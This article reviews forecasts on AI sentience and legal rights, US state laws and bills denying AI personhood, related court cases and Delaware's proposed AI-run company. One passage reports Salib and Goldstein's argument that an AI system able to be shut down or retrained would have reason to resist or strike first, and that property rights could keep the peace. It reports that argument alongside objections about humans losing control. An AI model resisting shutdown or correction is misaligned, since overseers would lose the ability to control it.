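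Forecasting on that question closes at the end of 2029, although administrators have until 2099 to resolve it. On 20 June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system was February 2033, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2029 to June 2041. If that median is right, forecasters will have to make their final predictions before they have seen an AGI or know which company will build it.

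### What forecasters got wrong about opinion

Two resolved questions about what people believe suggest that Metaculus users overestimate belief in AI minds. In December 2019, *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (Pablo, 2019) asked what percentage of respondents in the next large survey of professional philosophers would accept that future AI systems could be conscious. The 59 forecasters expected 52.7%, but the result, in October 2021, was 39.2%.

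The other case comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, began in 2021. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) describes the design. In November and December 2021, the institute surveyed 1,232 American adults online, whom the polling company Ipsos had recruited to match the census. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and weighted the answers to correct remaining differences from the population. They held back the results while Metaculus users forecast five of them from 28 February to 13 March 2022. Because the answers already existed, the forecasts tested how well users understood the public rather than how well they could predict future events.

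For four of the questions, respondents could choose "No opinion". The published results exclude those who did, but the last column of this table includes them.

| Statement or question | Forecasters | Forecast (middle half) | Result | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots/AIs could ever be sentient ("Yes") | 47 | 39% (27–51%) | 35% | 35% |
| Support for a global ban on developing sentience in robots/AIs | 35 | 24% (13–38%) | 58% | 48% |
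| Support for legal rights for sentient robots/AIs | 30 | 15% (8–25%) | 37% | 32% |
| Welfare of robots/AIs is among the most important social issues | 37 | 4% (1.5–7%) | 30% | 27% |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations | 31 | 66% (53–78%) | 69% | 63% |

The forecasters came close to the survey results on whether AI could be sentient and whether it might harm future generations, though they slightly overestimated belief in AI sentience. About 42% of respondents weren't sure whether AI could be sentient, 24% said it couldn't, and 18% thought sentient AI already existed.

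Support for legal rights was more than twice what forecasters expected, whether or not people with no opinion are counted, and fell well outside the middle half of their forecasts. Metaculus gives the community prediction on this question a baseline score of −20.5, worse than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers, and a peer score of 55.6. For the proposed ban, the scores are −37.8 and 53.5. On both questions, as on the European question in 2017, the community prediction was better than the typical forecaster's but still poor.

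Part of the error may have come from misjudging how people answer surveys rather than what they think about AI. The results count "somewhat agree" as agreement, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, nearly a third of those with an opinion agreed that the welfare of robots and AIs was one of the most important social issues in the world. It is hard to believe that so many would have raised the subject themselves. The forecasters' 4% might have been closer if the survey had asked people to name the most important issues in their own words.

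The survey's designers made similar mistakes. Before collecting the data, the institute's researchers predicted 77 results, giving each a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 62 answers should have fallen inside their ranges, but only 53 did. Of the 24 that fell outside, 18 were above the range.

These results do not show that the 13% forecast for 2035 is too low. The statement about legal rights concerned sentient AIs, and most respondents did not think any AI was sentient. Someone can support both rights for sentient AI and a ban on creating it, and a legislator looking at these figures would see more support for the ban.

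In the 2023 wave of AIMS, conducted after ChatGPT had made talking to AI an everyday experience, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, only one point more than in 2021. One in five adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave in 2025 and that moral concern for AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, but it gives no newer figure for legal rights.

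## US laws and court cases on AI personhood, 2022 to 2026

In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave about a 15% chance that AI would gain legal rights or protection from abuse somewhere in the United States before 2035. By the autumn of 2026, four states had passed laws denying AI personhood, and no state had given an AI system any rights.

### Four laws and a dozen bills

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and AI was a minor part of it. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) by Matthew Liebman, a law professor who opposes such statutes. The Idaho law provides that AI, animals, inanimate objects and the environment "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Under Utah's 2024 law,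 a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or a long list of other things that includes land, plants and weather.

North Dakota's 2023 bill began as a similar ban that also covered corporations. Lawmakers then replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes, so Liebman does not count the result as a prohibition, but Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) described it as one. Tennessee's law of April 2026 also defines "person". The bill tracker FastDemocracy summarises it as clarifying that the term, as used in the state code, does not include AI, an algorithm, a program, computer hardware or any type of machine. The bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2.

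Of these four laws, only Idaho's and Utah's expressly forbid granting AI systems personhood. A later legislature could still repeal either one. The two laws mainly constrain judges and officials, who might otherwise have recognised an AI system as a person without a statute.

Counts of the bills vary more. In June 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* counted at least nine states that had introduced or enacted such measures, though it still listed Tennessee's as pending. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), published on 1 September, counted bills in 12 states since 2022 and four laws. Two weeks later, a Kentucky legislator announced another bill, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). The table covers the states named in these sources.

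| State | What the measure does or would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting personhood to AI | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state code | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI and machines from the definition of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood | House passed it 94–2 in March 2026; not law by September |
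| Ohio | Denies personhood and declares AI non-sentient | Unlikely to pass in 2026 |
| Missouri | Declares AI non-sentient; also copies Utah's list of non-persons | Not law by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Declares AI not conscious; bars it from marrying or holding other rights | Did not pass |
| South Carolina, Washington | Copy Utah's list of non-persons | Not law by September 2026 |
| Kentucky | Denies personhood and bars using AI as a shield from criminal liability | Announced September 2026 |

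The Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin bills go furthest. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and bar them from being considered to have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". All three bills would also bar AI systems from such things as marrying, owning property or holding office in a company. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, defended his bill by saying that only humans are made in the image of God. Asked about machines that talk, he replied that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". His bill has little time left, and *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for regulating AI.

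A law declaring AI systems non-sentient could matter more than one denying them personhood. A state that denied them personhood could still ban cruelty to them, but if it had also declared them non-sentient by law, it would find it awkward to justify the ban as a way to prevent their suffering.

### The case for the bans

Sponsors' most practical worry is that companies will blame their software for accidents. Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, said he wanted to act early so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The law professor Sital Kalantry told SAN that if a self-driving car were a legal person, someone it injured might not be able to hold the manufacturer liable. A Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, proposed the Kentucky bill, so the worry is not confined to Republicans.

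No company can use that excuse at present, because no AI system is a legal person. Victims have a more immediate difficulty. Another law professor, Michael Froomkin, told SAN that in some states it is unclear whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which have different liability rules. A New Jersey bill introduced in October 2026 would settle that by treating chatbots as products. Providers could then be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill addresses blame-shifting more directly than a personhood statute does.

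The worry about the future is better founded, because AI personhood could let owners limit their liability. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats it as a grant of limited liability in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread a business across many of them. If an owner divided $5 million equally among 100 AI persons, someone injured by one of them could collect only $50,000. Zucca adds that many such entities would run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once, and insurers could not pool the risks in the usual way.

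Some sponsors also fear that wider personhood would dilute human rights. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds this belief in the legislative history of both the Idaho and Utah laws. The fear is easy to understand for voting. AI Frontiers opposes the bans but accepts that a company could create a large bloc of voters by copying a system many times. It is much harder to see how letting an AI system sign a lease, as corporations already can, would reduce anyone's rights.

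### The case against them

AI Frontiers' main objection is that the bans rule out a class of legal tools before anyone knows which will be useful. For example, a law could allow an AI system to be sued and give it no other legal status, which would carry few of the risks of giving it a vote. AI Frontiers would prefer narrow prohibitions, such as one on marriage between humans and AI systems, and small trials of limited legal status.

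An article in The Regulatory Review objects to legislatures settling a scientific dispute. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. The article proposes that the laws lapse after ten years unless renewed, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies should require legislators to reconsider them. Its claim that the laws close the question "permanently" is too strong, because an ordinary majority can repeal them. But repeal would require an open vote to make machines eligible for personhood, which many legislators would find harder than leaving an old law in place.

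The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving advanced AI systems contract and property rights would make humans safer. An AI system with its own goals that humans could switch off or retrain at will would have little to lose by resisting. Humans would know this, so each side would have a reason to attack first. Enforceable contracts would let both sides expect years of gains from trade, which a fight would end. Each side would then have reason to keep the peace if those gains were worth more than what it could win by attacking first. The proposal includes property rights because an AI system that could not keep what it earned would gain nothing from a promise of payment.

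AI Frontiers adds that a court could deter a system with assets by fining it or cutting off its computing power. This might work whether or not the system was conscious, as long as it needed those resources to pursue its goals.

Maynard would probably answer that the company that built the system should pay for the harm, and that an AI with its own bank account is the scapegoat he wants to prevent. A second answer is that owning property would give AI power. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre make this case in *The Rights Monster* (2026), arguing that almost any right granted to AI starts a slide towards humans losing control. They want natural persons to control every AI system, and they want AI decisions to be readable in court so that no one can use a system to avoid liability.

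Salib and Goldstein's proposal matters most when humans and an AI would both lose a lot in a fight. A weaker system that humans can easily switch off does not need a contract to keep it peaceful, and one that could defeat humans might take their property without trading for it. The proposal also assumes that the AI expects human courts to keep their promises to it. These limits give legislators a good reason not to grant AIs property rights yet, but they do not support an indefinite ban.

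### Statutes, ordinances and bans on abuse

The most direct way for the 2035 question to resolve Yes is for one of the 46 states without a law denying AI personhood to pass a statute granting it. No state has passed such a statute. One that gave an AI a single enforceable right would probably be enough.

A city might act sooner. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, approved a measure giving the Snohomish River legal rights, according to The Regulatory Review. No American city is known to have done the same for an AI system. Such an ordinance would probably count, but it might not last. Three months after the Everett vote, a state representative introduced the Washington bill in the table, which would bar legal status for both rivers and AI systems. The question's detailed criteria determine whether an ordinance would still count if the state later struck it down.

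A ban on abusing AI systems would fit the other half of the title. No state has enacted one to protect the systems themselves, but none of the four non-personhood laws appears to forbid such a ban. This makes a ban more plausible than personhood, particularly if people become attached to companion chatbots or household robots.

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave some of its Claude models a form of protection by letting them end persistently abusive conversations, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. The forecast was still low three months later, so Metaculus users evidently did not think a company's own policy was enough.

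### The courts

A judge could recognise an AI system's rights without a new statute. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told SAN that "person" has had "a very flexible meaning over time" in American law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) warns that because law develops by analogy, courts could reason from the rights of corporations to some form of personhood for AI.

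The closest attempts have failed. Thaler lost his patent case, which concerned only inventorship. Animals have had better-organised advocates, but in 2022 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, failed to persuade New York's highest court to recognise an elephant named Happy as a person with a right to liberty. Liebman notes that courts in such cases often leave the matter to legislatures, which is a problem for campaigners in states whose legislatures have already said no.

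The same group is challenging Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending at the end of June 2026. A win could let Utah's judges consider nonhuman personhood again, but it would not give any AI system a right, so it should not resolve the Metaculus question. A later ruling that an AI system had a right should resolve it. A trial judge's ruling might be enough, although a higher court could reverse it, as happened to the Australian ruling for DABUS.

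Free-speech cases are less likely to lead to a Yes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to dismiss the case on that ground and was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. Even if the company had won, the right would have belonged to the company or its users, whereas a Yes would require a court to say that the chatbot itself had a right to speak.

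### Companies run by AI

An AI system can already run a business without legal status. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened as an experiment in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, may create a type of company whose legally recognised manager is an AI agent.

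John Nay, the head of the software company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue for this "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They say that AI agents will do business regardless of the law, and that a registered company would give anyone the agents harm an entity to sue. Without the AIC, they warn, this business will move offshore. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would help run the scheme and that Nay's firm is helping to design it.

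The "legal identity" in the headline belongs to the company. The June 2026 draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would require each AIC to have a single owner, called its member, who must be a human or an ordinary Delaware business entity. The AIC could sue and be sued, but only the member could start a lawsuit in its name. An operating agreement would bind the AI agent, the company and the member, but only the company and the member could enforce it, so the agent would have duties without matching rights. The member could change the agent's training, and every applicant would have to swear that it could shut the agent down.

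The member would not normally have to pay the AIC's debts. That protection would fail if the AIC lacked adequate capital, or if the member used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking or let it do business outside its stated purpose. This partly answers Zucca's objection, because the member would have to keep topping up the company's funds and creditors could enforce that duty. A committee would also choose the participants during a 30-month trial. A permanent law without such a committee would make it easier to set up many thinly funded companies. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, already considers the protection too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents and warned that federal legislation might follow.

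Nobody had introduced the Delaware bill by 19 November, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. If it passed, it should not count as giving AI legal rights, because the rights would belong to the company and its owner. The argument for a Yes would rest on one definition in the draft, which lets "person" include an AI agent where the word refers to the company's manager. That definition is a drafting convenience and gives the agent no rights. But Metaculus resolved its European question Yes in 2017 even though the European Parliament had not made any robot a person, so there is some chance that headlines about a "legal identity" would lead to a Yes here too.

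No other country appears to have made an AI system a legal person by early December 2026. The best-known apparent exception is Saudi Arabia, which announced at an investment conference in October 2017 that it was giving citizenship to a humanoid robot named Sophia. There is no sign that the announcement gave the robot any right that a court would enforce.
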